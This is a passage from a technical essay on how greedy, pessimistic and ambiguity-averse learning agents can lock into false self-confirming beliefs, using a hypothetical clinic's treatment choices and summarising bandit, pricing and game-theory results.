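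The original proof covers only environments that the agent fully observes, so it does not apply when variables are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to agents that randomise, and shows that competence at a smaller range of goals is enough. It leaves open which environments or states can be reconstructed from a good policy when part of the world is hidden.

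Richens and colleagues prove that the guarantee disappears completely for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent can be optimal even when observers can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its behaviour. The clinic's agent, as described so far, is of this kind because its only goal is the next patient's recovery. It would correctly choose A with estimates of 0.99 for A and 0.02 for B, and nobody could tell from its prescriptions that both estimates were wrong.

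## When does an agent that never experiments find its mistake?

An agent that always gives the treatment it rates best will find out if that treatment is overrated, because it keeps collecting results on it. It collects no results on a treatment it underrates. In the clinic with the 80/20 split, the missing results did no lasting harm because A's recorded rate was still above B's true rate.

With the 90/10 split, the recorded recovery rates are 0.75 for B and 0.54 for A, so the agent gives B to everyone, and 55% recover. When the engineer retrains it on these patients, its estimate for B falls to 0.55, but its estimate for A stays at 0.54 because none of them received A. B is still one point ahead, so the agent keeps giving it indefinitely, although 70% would recover with A. Acting on the model corrected the larger error, which was the 20-point overestimate for B, but left the 16-point underestimate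 for A. As a result, 15 fewer patients in every 100 recover than would with A.

After that, the agent predicts that 55% of its own patients will recover, and 55% do. An engineer who compared forecasts with results would have no reason to suspect a fault.

The agent corrects its mistake after an 87/13 split, which leaves A's recorded rate just above 0.55, but stays wrong after an 88/12 split.

These figures are averages, and because the margin is only one point, the agent can still switch to A by chance. If the engineer retrains it on its first 1,000 patients alone, there is about a one in four chance that fewer than 54% of them recovered. The agent then switches to A, sees 70% recover and stays with A. If the engineer waits for 10,000 patients, the chance is about one in 45. An agent that pools its results with 500 old cases of B has only about one chance in 5,000 of ever switching this way,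 because its estimate of B's recovery rate approaches 55% from above and rarely falls below 54%.

### Decoys

Computer scientists call a repeated choice of this kind a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the agent picks one action and sees its reward, and the choice has no effect on later rounds. The clinic's agent is greedy, so it never experiments on purpose.

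There are good reasons to use a greedy agent. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that experimenting burdens the current user mainly to benefit later ones, and makes a system harder to build. A shopping site also can't force its customers to try new products. If they all buy whatever has the best reviews, they collectively behave like a greedy agent.

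Greedy agents can get stuck even without confounding. Suppose the clinic has no old charts and starts with one randomly chosen patient on each treatment. With probability 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, the patient on A fails to recover and the patient on B recovers. The average for A is then 0 and the average for B always stays above 0, so the agent gives B forever.

Slivkins and colleagues look for the exact condition under which this can happen when the agent knows something about how the actions' rewards are related. Their agent has K actions and a finite list F of candidate reward functions. Each function assigns an average reward between 0 and 1 to every action, and the true function, f\*, is on the list. At each step, the agent picks the function that best fits its data by least squares, takes the action with the highest average reward under that function, and adds the result to its data.

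An inferior action a is self-identifiable if it is inferior under every function f in F for which f(a) = f\*(a). In other words, learning the true value of a is enough to show that something else is better. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior actions are. A decoy is a function f_dec in F whose favourite action a_dec satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*)

where a\* is the action that is really best. A decoy is therefore wrong about which action is best but exactly right about the value of the action it recommends. It follows from the definitions that a problem is self-identifiable if and only if F contains no decoy.

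The theorem concerns the agent's regret R(t), the total reward it has lost by round t compared with always taking a\*. Let T₀ be the number of data points it starts with, and let Γ(f) be the smallest nonzero difference, on any action, between f and another function in F. If there is no decoy, then

E[R(t)] ≤ T₀ + (K / Γ(f\*))² · O(log t)

so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each action, then it takes a_dec in every later round with some probability

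p_dec ≥ e^(−O(K / Γ(f_dec)²))

and its expected loss grows by at least p_dec × (f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec)) per round, without end.

The first half of the proof starts from an inferior action that the agent has taken roughly K/Γ² times. By then its average reward is so close to the true value that any candidate with a different value for this action fits the data worse than f\* does. The agent's chosen function must therefore have the correct value for this action. If the problem is self-identifiable, any function with that value assigns a higher value to some other action, so the agent won't take this one again.

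For the second half, Slivkins and colleagues combine two unlucky events. In the first, the single starting sample of every other action is close to the decoy's value for that action. In the second, the running average of the decoy's own action always stays close to that action's true value. When both happen, the decoy fits best in every round. The events involve different actions, so they are independent, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen.

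When the greedy agent succeeds, its success owes little to its greedy strategy. Slivkins and colleagues prove that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm succeeds if it avoids actions whose value it has determined and knows to be inferior.

At the clinic, the true function gives A the value 0.70 and B the value 0.55. If the agent considers every pair of values possible, any pair with B at 0.55 and A below that, such as A at 0.54, is a decoy.

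If the agent knew that the two values summed to 1.25, there would be no decoy, because learning that B is worth 0.55 would reveal that A is worth 0.70. Slivkins and colleagues mention two actions with a known sum as a case where greedy agents succeed. The agent would switch to A after 1,400 patients on B, even with 500 old records of each treatment from the 90/10 clinic still in its data. The best-fitting pair of values that sums to 1.25 would start at 0.73 for B and 0.52 for A, and by then would have reached 0.625 for both. Nobody is likely to know the sum of two cure rates, but a reliable report that A cures at least 60% of patients would work just as well, since it rules out every function in which 0.55 is the best available value.

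### Which problems contain decoys

Knowing how rewards are related is often not enough. Slivkins and colleagues examine several standard kinds of bandit problem, with values rounded to a grid so that F is finite, and find decoys for almost all instances.

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For example, a machine might have two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and a true average reward of 0.6 times the first setting plus 0.2 times the second. The best setting is (+1, +1), which yields 0.8. An agent that believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.2 will choose (+1, −1), expecting 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and will get 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is wrong about both weights, including the sign of the second, but its errors cancel at the one setting it uses. The general proof constructs the mistaken belief in the same way, by reversing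 the sign of the smallest weight and choosing the others so that the expected reward equals the actual one.

In a Lipschitz bandit, the agent knows only a limit on how fast the reward can change as the action changes. For almost any inferior action, there is then a decoy under which that action is best. The decoy gives the action its true reward and gives other actions rewards that fall with distance from it, as fast as the limit allows.

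Polynomial bandits, where the reward is a polynomial in a single number such as a dose, also have decoys. Suppose the true reward at dose a is c − g(a − μ)², which peaks at height c when a = μ. A decoy whose peak is s to the left and gs² lower meets the true curve at the decoy's own peak. Slivkins and colleagues use the smallest possible shift, so the agent loses very little reward, but the algebra also works for larger shifts. With g = 1, a true curve with a peak height of 0.80 has a decoy with a peak height of 0.71 at a dose 0.3 units lower.

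A greedy agent can find its mistake if its cases vary. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about each case before it acts, so the action it prefers can differ from case to case. Suppose the clinic's charts also record how well each patient absorbs A. Half absorb it well, which raises A's cure rate by 5 points, and half absorb it badly, which lowers it by 5. Absorption is unrelated to severity or the doctors' choices. The 90/10 charts then show a cure rate for A of 0.59 among good absorbers and 0.49 among poor ones. Once the estimate for B has fallen to 0.55, the agent gives A to the good absorbers, and 75% of them recover.

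Whether the agent also switches the poor absorbers to A depends on its model. If it models absorption as a known adjustment to a common base rate, the results from the good absorbers raise its estimate of that rate to 0.70. It then expects A to cure 65% of the poor absorbers and switches them too. If it keeps a separate estimate for each group, the estimate for poor absorbers stays at 0.49 and the agent keeps giving them B.

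Slivkins and colleagues find that the same pattern holds generally. Linear contextual bandits are self-identifiable when each action's possible feature lists vary independently of the other actions' lists and span the whole space of weights. Whatever rule the agent follows, it then gets enough independent equations from the cases it meets to solve for every weight. Tiny variations are enough in principle, but the known bounds on the loss after T rounds, roughly √T/σ, grow as the size σ of the variations shrinks.

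Variety in the cases an agent meets helps when its model can generalize from one kind of case to another. It doesn't help if one action has a feature that no other action shares and the agent has underrated that feature's effect, because the agent never takes the action and so never learns the true effect. Variety also fails to help in almost all Lipschitz contextual bandits, because knowing that similar cases have similar rewards does not let an agent draw conclusions about cases unlike those it has tried.

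The theorem also extends to agents that observe more than a reward, including reinforcement learners that act over many steps. F is then a finite list of world models, and the agent follows the best policy for whichever model makes its history most likely. A decoy must match the whole distribution of rewards and observations that its best policy produces. Recording more about each outcome adds to what a decoy must match, so it can remove some decoys.

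### Bad luck and biased records

The theorem makes two assumptions that may not hold for a confounded agent. One is that the true function is in F. This holds in the clinic if the agent considers every pair of values, but in other cases F may not contain the true function.

The other assumption is that the starting data are noisy but unbiased. Every starting reward is a random draw from the true distribution for its action, as if someone had assigned that action without any hidden knowledge. An agent can then start with a false belief only through bad luck, and Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of failure may be very small. If the clinic's agent considers all rates in whole percentage points, Γ is 0.01 and K/Γ² is 20,000, so the lower bound on the probability of getting stuck is e to the power of minus some multiple of 20,000. The real probability can be far higher,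 as it is when the agent starts with one patient on each treatment, but it falls quickly as unbiased data accumulate. With 500 randomly assigned patients on A, the chance that fewer than 55% recover is about one in a trillion.

When the records are confounded, more data makes a bad start more likely rather than less. At the 90/10 clinic, A's recorded rate falls below 0.55 about two times in three with 500 records of A, and almost always with 50,000. The doctors' habits systematically produce the bad start that would otherwise take extraordinarily bad luck.

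Slivkins and colleagues prove nothing about confounded data, so applying their result to it is an inference. The inference relies on the definition of a decoy, which does not depend on how the agent came to believe it. An agent that starts out believing "A is worth 0.54", with many records to support it, is in the same position as one that reached that belief through very bad luck, and it sees the same results from then on.

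The optimistic half of the theorem seems to hold even when the agent starts with biased records, though with a delay. A fixed set of old records adds a fixed amount to the misfit of the true function. If the agent keeps taking an action, the misfit of any function that is wrong about that action grows without limit and eventually exceeds that fixed amount. The delay is proportional to the number of old records, as it was when the engineer at the 80/20 clinic pooled old and new patients.

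### Does planning ahead help?

A greedy agent never gives up a reward today to learn something useful for tomorrow. A forward-looking agent might, so it is more likely to try A at some point. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studies such an agent in economics. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown quantities, updates them as results come in, and maximises its total reward over an infinite future, with later rewards counting for less. Its beliefs settle down in the long run, but not necessarily on the truth. The optimal plan leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others.

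*A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) gives a simple example. A decision maker chooses between a safe action that always pays 2 and a risky one that pays either 3 or 0. The decision maker knows that the chance of a 3 is either 1/2, which makes the risky action worth 1.5 on average, or 5/6, which makes it worth 2.5. Suppose the true chance is 5/6, so the risky action is better.

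Suppose the decision maker starts with even odds between the two possibilities and values a reward in the next round at 95% of the same reward now. The risky action then looks exactly as good as the safe one and also provides information, so the decision maker tries it. A 0 is three times as likely when the chance of a 3 is 1/2 as when it is 5/6. One 0 therefore raises the probability of the bad case to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

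The risky action is still worth trying after one 0, but not after two. Its expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.6, which is 0.4 less than the safe action pays, and the one in ten chance of discovering a better action is too small to justify that loss. The decision maker therefore switches to the safe action. Since this pays 2 in either case, it provides no further evidence, and the decision maker stays 90% sure that the risky action is worse. Two zeros at the start have a probability of 1/36, and other unlucky sequences lead to the same result.

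The decision maker reasoned correctly, because its plan is the best available when averaged over both possibilities, weighted by its initial beliefs. But the plan does badly in some of the cases where the risky action is better. A more patient decision maker would require stronger evidence before giving up on the risky action, so it would get stuck less often.

Battigalli and Lanzani also explain why planning ahead does not change the kind of long-run outcome an agent can reach. The agent expects its belief tomorrow to equal, on average, its belief today, so the martingale convergence theorem implies that the belief converges. Once it has converged, all the possibilities the agent still considers must give the same predictions about the action it keeps taking, or new results would keep shifting the belief. The agent then has nothing to learn from that action, so it must be taking the action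 for its immediate reward. The belief it ends up with is self-confirming, which means it may be false but is consistent with all the data that acting on it produces. The proof assumes that the agent gave the truth some probability at the start and that its best action is unique.

How much planning would help at the 90/10 clinic depends on the number of records. Suppose the agent has learned B's true rate of 0.55 and takes the records for A at face value. With 500 records of A, 54% of them recoveries, it would estimate about a one in three chance that A cures more than 55%. A patient agent would then test A. With 50,000 records, it would put the chance at less than one in 200,000, and no reasonable amount of patience would make a test seem worthwhile. An agent experiments because it is uncertain, and a large set of confounded records removes its uncertainty without removing its error. It would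 see a reason to test A if it allowed that the records might be confounded.

### Two demand curves

A seller who does not know how demand depends on price has a similar problem. In 1974, Michael Rothschild showed that a seller who plans ahead optimally, with a finite set of prices to choose from, may still settle on the wrong one. Andrew McLennan later showed that this can happen even when the seller can charge any price in a continuous range. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012) describes both results.

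*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical example of a seller who does not plan ahead and offers each customer the price with the highest expected revenue under current beliefs. Prices range from 0.5 to 1.5. The seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p (steep demand) or 0.8 − 0.3p (flat demand). The best price is 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat.

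The two lines cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case, so the seller cannot tell from sales at that price which line is correct. If the seller believes with probability 2/3 that demand is flat, the price with the highest expected revenue is exactly 1. The seller then keeps charging 1, because the resulting sales never change that belief. This loses about 6% of the possible revenue if demand is flat and 8% if it is steep.

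The seller does not have to start at 2/3 to end up there. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight demand lines the belief can approach 2/3 but can never jump over it. A seller who starts at 1/2 must therefore end either at 2/3 or at 0, certain that demand is steep. Since the expected belief never changes,

1/2 = P(stuck) × 2/3 + (1 − P(stuck)) × 0

which makes P(stuck) 3/4. The seller always gets stuck if demand is flat, and half the time if it is steep.

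A less careful seller would avoid this trap. Only a seller who averages over both lines would charge 1, because the best price is 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. Tehrani and colleagues study a seller who always charges the best price for whichever curve has fit the sales better so far. At 0.78, 70% of customers buy if demand is steep and 57% if it is flat. At 1.33, the figures are 20% and 40%. Sales at either price therefore help show which curve is right, and they prove that this seller's total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive. In the greedy theorem's terms, neither line is a decoy for the other. The theorem's agent commits to one function at a time, so its guarantee does not cover an agent that hedges between several.

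Even a seller who sets prices by averaging the possible demand curves does not always get stuck. Harrison and colleagues also try two S-shaped curves that cross at a price of 0.95, where sales can't show which curve is right. As the seller's belief in one curve rises past 0.54, the best price under the average jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The jump skips 0.95, and the seller quickly learns which curve is right.

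With the straight lines, a little deliberate experimentation solves the problem. Harrison and colleagues simulated a seller who charges 0.5 whenever the seller's belief comes within 0.3 of 2/3, and otherwise behaves as before. Over 2,000 customers, this seller lost the equivalent of the ideal revenue from only 4.1 customers. Without the change, getting stuck would lose the ideal revenue from about 100 customers. The loss is small because the seller knows both candidate lines and can calculate where learning will stop.

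## Does pessimism keep the agent away from the actions that would reveal the error?

The greedy agent at the 80/20 clinic finds its mistake because it switches to A after learning that B cures 55% of patients. It switches because A's cure rate in the doctors' charts is 58%, only three points higher. A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing them, so A scores 0.58 minus the penalty. If that penalty is above 0.03 and the agent is sure of B's rate, A scores below B and the agent keeps prescribing B.

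With 500 records of A, the penalty from Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula is 0.066, so A scores 0.514. Bringing the penalty down to 0.03 would take about 2,400 records of A. At the 90/10 clinic, no number of records is enough, but the greedy agent also stays with B there.

The penalty on A doesn't shrink while the agent keeps choosing B. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies agents that start with old records and then act for themselves. Its penalty has almost the same formula, with a count that includes both the old records of an action and the times the agent has taken it since. Each new patient on B raises only B's count, so the agent becomes surer of B while its uncertainty about A stays the same.

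B's score falls for a while because the new patients do worse than the charts predicted. If the engineer pools them with the 500 old cases, the score drops from 0.634 to a low of about 0.543 and then climbs towards 0.55, staying well above A's 0.514 throughout.

Discarding the old cases of B could correct the agent's error, but only if the engineer retrains early. If the engineer retrains after 1,000 new patients, B has an estimate of 0.55 and a penalty of 0.047, so it scores 0.503. The agent then tries A, and 70% of those patients recover. If the engineer waits until 2,000 new patients, B scores 0.517 and the agent keeps choosing it.

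Some versions of pessimism are worse. In the one that Sentenac and colleagues define, an action's score is the highest lower bound it has had so far, so it can rise but never fall. That makes sense in their setting because old and new rewards for an action come from the same distribution, so a valid lower bound stays valid. At the clinic, B would keep the score it got from the doctors' charts no matter how many patients failed to recover, so the agent would never switch to A, even with unlimited records.

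Pessimism doesn't protect an agent against ordinary bad luck either. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who choose in turn between two products after reading all the earlier reviews, which are unconfounded. A pessimistic customer values each product below its average review, but within a confidence interval around that average. If all the customers are pessimists, nearly everyone is about as likely to end up with the worse product as when all customers go by the averages, whatever the degree of pessimism.

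When all customers are optimists, valuing products at the top of the interval, the chance of such a failure shrinks exponentially as η grows. Even a small share of optimists provides most of this benefit, because everyone else reads their reviews.

The same would happen at the 80/20 clinic if one prescriber in twenty added the penalty to the estimate instead of subtracting it, and all the prescribers learned from pooled records. These optimists would switch to A after about 850 patients on B. By roughly the 3,500th patient, their results would have raised A's pessimistic score above B's, and the other prescribers would switch too.

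### Known odds and unknown odds

Economists have studied this kind of caution as ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known odds over those with unknown odds. Suppose the clinic's agent has learned that B cures 55% of patients, and thinks A is equally likely to cure 70% or 46%. If the agent averages the two figures, it expects A to cure 58%, so it tries A and soon learns which figure is right. If it assumes the worst, it expects A to cure only 46%, so it keeps choosing B and never collects the evidence that would correct it if the true figure is 70%.

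There are degrees between these two. Under the smooth ambiguity criterion, which economists use to describe them, the value of an action a is

V(a) = φ⁻¹( E[ φ(U(a, θ)) ] )

Here U(a, θ) is the average payoff of a if model θ is true, the expectation runs over the agent's beliefs about θ, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent simply averages. The more φ bends downwards, the more the bad possibilities count, and in the limit the agent considers only the worst one. With φ(u) = −e^(−λu), the clinic's agent values A at

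0.58 − (1/λ) ln cosh(0.12λ)

which drops below 0.55 when λ exceeds about 4.35. The value of B stays at 0.55 for every λ, because both of the agent's models agree about B.

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove a theorem based on this difference between the familiar action and the rest. In their model, members of large populations repeatedly meet at random to play the same game. Each player sees only part of what happened, often just their own payoff. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every strategy in use is the best one given some belief that is consistent with what its users observe, but that belief may be wrong about the strategies they don't use.

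The theorem states that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows, or at least never shrinks, as ambiguity aversion increases. The proof is short. Let s\* be a strategy that a less averse player (with function ψ) keeps using, let s be any alternative, and let φ belong to a more averse player with the same beliefs. Then

V_φ(s\*) = U(s\*) = V_ψ(s\*) ≥ V_ψ(s) ≥ V_φ(s)

The two equalities hold because both players have learned the true average payoff of s\*, so their attitudes to ambiguity no longer affect its value. The less averse player sticks with s\* because of the first inequality. The last inequality holds because more aversion can only lower the value of an untested strategy, so the more averse player is content with s\* too.

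Their main example uses two games of matching pennies, in which a player wins by correctly guessing whether the opponent shows heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, and the high-stakes game pays 4 for a win and 0 for a loss. The player can also decline to play and take a sure payment a little above 1, say 1.25. In equilibrium, opponents show heads half the time in any game that people play, so the low-stakes game is worth 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game is worth 2.

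A player who is neutral towards ambiguity always ends up in the high-stakes game, because betting on the likelier side there has an expected payoff of at least 2, whatever share of opponents the player expects to show heads. But an ambiguity-averse player who has only ever played for low stakes may think it equally likely that the high-stakes opponents all show heads or all show tails. Either bet then pays 4 or 0 with equal odds, and the player may prefer the 1.5 they expect from the low-stakes game. With the exponential φ, this happens once λ reaches about 0.26. Once λ reaches about 2.4, a player can settle for the sure 1.25 from not playing, and so learn nothing about either game.

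### When the theorem applies

The argument requires players to observe their payoffs. Otherwise they don't learn what their usual strategy is worth, and it stays as ambiguous as the others. In a version of Battigalli and colleagues' example where the player never sees the result, the set of equilibria no longer grows steadily with ambiguity aversion. A clinic that didn't record recoveries would be in the same position as that player.

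The players also can't commit to letting a random device choose for them. In the high-stakes game, a coin toss between heads and tails is worth 2 whatever the opponents do, so a player who could commit to it would face no ambiguity. If players can commit to such devices, ambiguity aversion has no effect on the set of equilibria. The clinic's most cautious agent still wouldn't randomise, because any mixture of A and B has a worst case below 0.55.

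The trap can exist only if what a player observes depends on what the player does. If every strategy gives the same information about the other players, all these equilibria coincide with Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is actually best given what the others do. In the clinic, every strategy would give the same information if each chart also showed how the patient would have done on the other treatment.

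The theorem is about which habits can last, not how likely an agent is to adopt them. At the clinic, ambiguity aversion adds no lasting habits, because an agent that is neutral towards ambiguity but convinced that A cures 46% will also prescribe B forever. Aversion matters there because it leads an agent with more balanced beliefs to do the same.

### Certainty traps

*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies how an agent forms its habits. The agent plans ahead and foresees how its own attitude to ambiguity will affect its later choices. The paper proves that the agent's actions and beliefs settle into a self-confirming equilibrium if its beliefs come to fit the data it generates.

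They then compare an averse agent with a neutral one that starts from the same beliefs. The averse agent would stop experimenting at any belief where the neutral agent would. If only one action has unknown odds, as at the clinic, the averse agent also settles at least as fast, and in any run of events where the neutral agent fails to settle on the truly best action, the averse agent fails too. They call this a "certainty trap", in which the agent keeps choosing an action whose odds it already knows and so learns nothing.

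With one unknown action, the set of self-confirming actions is the same for every degree of aversion, although aversion does change how often agents get trapped. The proof allows the beliefs to differ, so the neutral agent with pessimistic beliefs and the cautious agent with balanced beliefs can both keep choosing B.

A little aversion can be enough to keep the agent from testing, as an example with an urn shows. A third of the balls are black, and the others are yellow or green. The share of yellow balls is zero, one third or two thirds, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Each round it bets on a colour and wins 1 if that colour comes up. Black and yellow look equally good on average, so a neutral agent loses nothing by testing yellow. Battigalli and colleagues consider a plan to bet on yellow once, stay with it after a win and return to black for good after a loss. If the agent values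 a payoff in the next round at 39% of the same payoff now, it prefers this plan to always betting on black when λ is 1, but by the same formula its preference reverses when λ is 1.2.

If the true share of yellow is two thirds, the agent that tests yellow wins its first bet with probability 2/3 and goes on to learn that yellow is better. The other agent bets on black forever and wins half as often as it could.

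Battigalli and colleagues argue that an agent that dislikes uncertainty will typically pay more for information if it can buy it. Here, though, the agent can learn only by taking the action whose uncertain odds it dislikes, so this dislike can discourage experiments that would reduce the uncertainty.

An agent may decline information even when it costs little. In a variant of the urn, the share of yellow is either 5/12 or 1/4, with equal odds, and the agent can bet only on black or yellow. For a small fee, it can bet on black and also see the colour of the ball. A strongly averse agent (λ = 10) would like to pay the fee and, if it sees a yellow ball, bet on yellow next time. Seeing a yellow ball raises the average chance of yellow to 0.354, but the agent then values a bet on yellow at only 0.321, compared with 0.333 for black. It would therefore bet on black anyway, and because it can foresee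 this, it doesn't pay the fee.

The assumption of a single unknown action matters, because the paper also has a counterexample with two. In it, an agent can bet boldly, bet carefully or not bet. The bold bet is worth 9 on average in a good world and 1 in a bad one. The careful bet is worth exactly 5 in a good world and 4 in a bad one, so a single try shows which world it is. Not betting is worth 4.2. If the two worlds seem equally likely, a neutral agent bets boldly, since the bold bet averages 5 and the careful one 4.5. Even in a good world, the bold bet yields nothing one time in ten. After that result, the agent thinks a good world only 10% likely, stops betting and never finds out that the world is good. In the same world, an agent with moderate aversion bets carefully, learns the truth in one round and bets boldly from then on.

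Caution helps here because the most informative action isn't the one with the most uncertain payoff. Battigalli and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. The clinic isn't one of them, since the only way to learn about A there is to prescribe it.

### Fearing that every model is wrong

The agents so far are unsure which of their models is true, but they don't doubt that one of them is. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studies players who suspect that all their models are wrong. Such a player starts from a reference model q, considers every alternative model p, and values an action at

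min over p of [ U(a, p) + c(p, q) ]

The penalty c grows as p moves away from q. A lower penalty gives remote alternatives more weight, which makes the player more fearful. A player with several reference models combines their results.

The 2015 theorem does not carry over in general. In Formenti's counterexample, player 1 chooses between H, which yields 1 if the opponent plays L and 0 if the opponent plays R, and T, which yields 1/2 in either case. The opponent always plays L. Player 1 observes this and has the correct model, under which H is the best reply.

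Let p be the probability of L in an alternative model, and let the penalty on that model be κ(1 − p)². With κ = 1, the worst case is p = 1/2, where H is worth 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. T is worth only 1/2, so player 1 keeps playing H. With κ below 1/2, the worst case is p = 0, where H is worth only κ, so player 1 switches to T. Playing H is therefore an equilibrium when player 1 is less fearful (κ = 1) but not when player 1 is more fearful (κ below 1/2).

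The first step of the 2015 proof fails if the player distrusts every model. In that proof, experience fixed the value of the familiar action, and aversion could lower only the value of the others. But a player who distrusts every model also distrusts the one that experience supports, so distrust lowers the value of the familiar action too, possibly by more than it lowers the value of the others.

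This kind of pessimism is unlikely to help the clinic's agent. It favors the action whose payoff depends least on the model being right, and an agent that was pessimistic about its 0.55 estimate for B would probably be at least as pessimistic about its estimate for A.

Formenti shows that two assumptions together restore the monotone result. The first, that payoffs are observable, is not enough by itself because it already held in the counterexample. The second is that a player evaluating an action rules out any alternative model whose predicted observations for that action differ from the reference model's. Formenti acknowledges that players who meet this second condition behave as if they no longer feared that their models were wrong, and are unsure only which one to use.

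Another theorem in the thesis holds without these assumptions. If players observe less about what the others did, every existing equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and new ones may appear.

### The case for pessimism

Pessimism works as intended for an agent that must commit to a policy before it can act. As Sentenac and colleagues recount, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the pessimistic rule can compete with any policy that the data cover well, however good or bad that policy is. Pessimism also has a better guarantee than optimism when the records come from people who chose nearly optimally. Optimism can lead to bad choices when the dataset is fixed. If every action but one has many records, an optimistic agent with a single decision to make will pick the untested one, even when some of the others are known to be good.

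Many organisations also want an assurance that a new policy won't do worse than the one it replaces, and Sentenac and colleagues describe several pessimistic methods with guarantees of this kind. At the clinic, the new policy does worse because of confounding. The doctors cured 640 of 1,000 patients because they could see who was severely ill, while the pessimistic agent that replaces them and stays with B cures 550.

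The best argument for avoiding untested actions is that some mistakes are permanent. In bandit theory, a bad trial is a small loss that the agent can make up later. Suppose the clinic expects 10,000 more patients, and the agent again thinks A is equally likely to cure 70% or 46% of them. Trying A on 100 patients loses at most 9 recoveries on average and may gain almost 1,500. Only an extremely cautious agent would turn that down. But suppose the trial might also cause a disaster that closes the clinic for good. The trial is then not worth running if the chance of disaster is above about 12%, and an agent that can't estimate that chance has a good reason to leave the action alone.

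This argument is much weaker for A, which the doctors have already given to 500 patients without any such disaster. The penalty doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends on the number of records and not on what could go wrong. A drug that might be slightly worse than expected gets the same penalty as one that might kill, if both have the same number of records.

Confounded records can also hide a danger from a pessimistic agent. Suppose a drug is fatal to patients with weak hearts, and doctors notice the weakness and never prescribe the drug to them, but don't record why. The drug will look safe in 50,000 charts, so the agent will give it only a tiny penalty. If the agent then gave the drug to everyone, it would kill the patients with weak hearts.

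### Pessimistic training followed by action

Sentenac and colleagues show that pessimism suits agents that will make only a few decisions, while optimism suits those that will make many. Pessimism does badly in the long run when the good actions have few records. They recommend an algorithm that starts with the pessimistic rule and moves gradually towards an optimistic one, and prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point. Their data are unconfounded, because the old records of each action come from the same distribution as the new results.

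On confounded records, optimism would lead the clinic's agent to try treatment A in some cases where greedy choice does not. At the 90/10 clinic with 500 records of A, adding the penalty to A's estimate as a bonus gives A an optimistic score of 0.606. B's optimistic score falls below that after about 2,800 new patients, and the agent tries A. Because the bonus, like the penalty, measures only a shortage of data, it is smaller when there are 50,000 records of each treatment. A's optimistic score is then only 0.547, and the agent stays with B.

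In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) train an agent on confounded data to look for a policy that is safe in the worst environment compatible with the records. On twelve Atari games with hidden confounders, it consistently did better than a standard deep Q-network, a common algorithm for learning to play from the screen. The agent assumes the worst about the confounding, and it learns from data that another policy produced. The study therefore supports this kind of pessimism as a way to use biased records, but it doesn't show whether such an agent would correct its beliefs by acting.

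*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) covers the case where an agent starts with confounded records and then learns online. The hidden information comes from better sensors than the agent has. According to the paper, learning directly from such data can lead to biased policies and poor performance once the agent acts.

A different approach uses optimism to collect data and pessimism to decide what to do with them. *Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that has to reach an apple. The demonstrations it learns from take a poor route over a wall. When the robot continues to learn with IQL, an offline algorithm also used for fine-tuning, it stays within the region the demonstrations cover. With a bonus for rarely visited places, it explores more widely and also reaches the apple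 by going under the wall.

The bonus distorts the robot's behaviour for as long as it lasts, and in practice training ends before it has faded. Mark and colleagues therefore train two policies. The first, an explorer pretrained on the old data, pursues both the task and the bonus. The second never acts during training. At the end, they train it with a pessimistic algorithm on all the data, old and new, using only the task reward.

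On simulated tasks with a robotic hand and a kitchen, the method raised the average performance of two fine-tuning algorithms, IQL by 26% and Cal-QL by 14%. In two locomotion tasks with no old data, it improved an online method by 165%. The set-up has no hidden confounder, so these gains show that the method can overcome poor coverage, which is a different fault from confounding.

The same procedure could still help at the clinic, since the explorer would prescribe A. Whether the final policy also chose A would depend on how much the explorer had done, because the last step pools the new results with the doctors' charts. If the explorer gave each treatment to n patients at the 80/20 clinic, the two penalties would be equal, and A would come out ahead only if

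290 + 0.70n > 350 + 0.55n

which requires more than 400 new patients on each treatment. At the 90/10 clinic, it would take more than 700. With fewer, the agent would have tried the better treatment, watched 70% of those patients recover, and still have chosen the worse one.

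## Can the agent's actions make its false beliefs come true?

The cautious agent stays wrong about treatment A because it gets no results from it. But an agent that gets plenty of results can also stay wrong, because its own actions can produce the results it expected.

A hypothetical hospital can give or withhold a single treatment. It has two equally large groups of patients, and its charts record each patient's group. In group 1, 70% of patients survive with the treatment and 30% without it. In group 2, 90% survive with it and 70% without it. Doctors have so far treated a randomly chosen half of each group, so the recorded survival rates are 50% for group 1 and 80% for group 2. No hidden variable biases these records.

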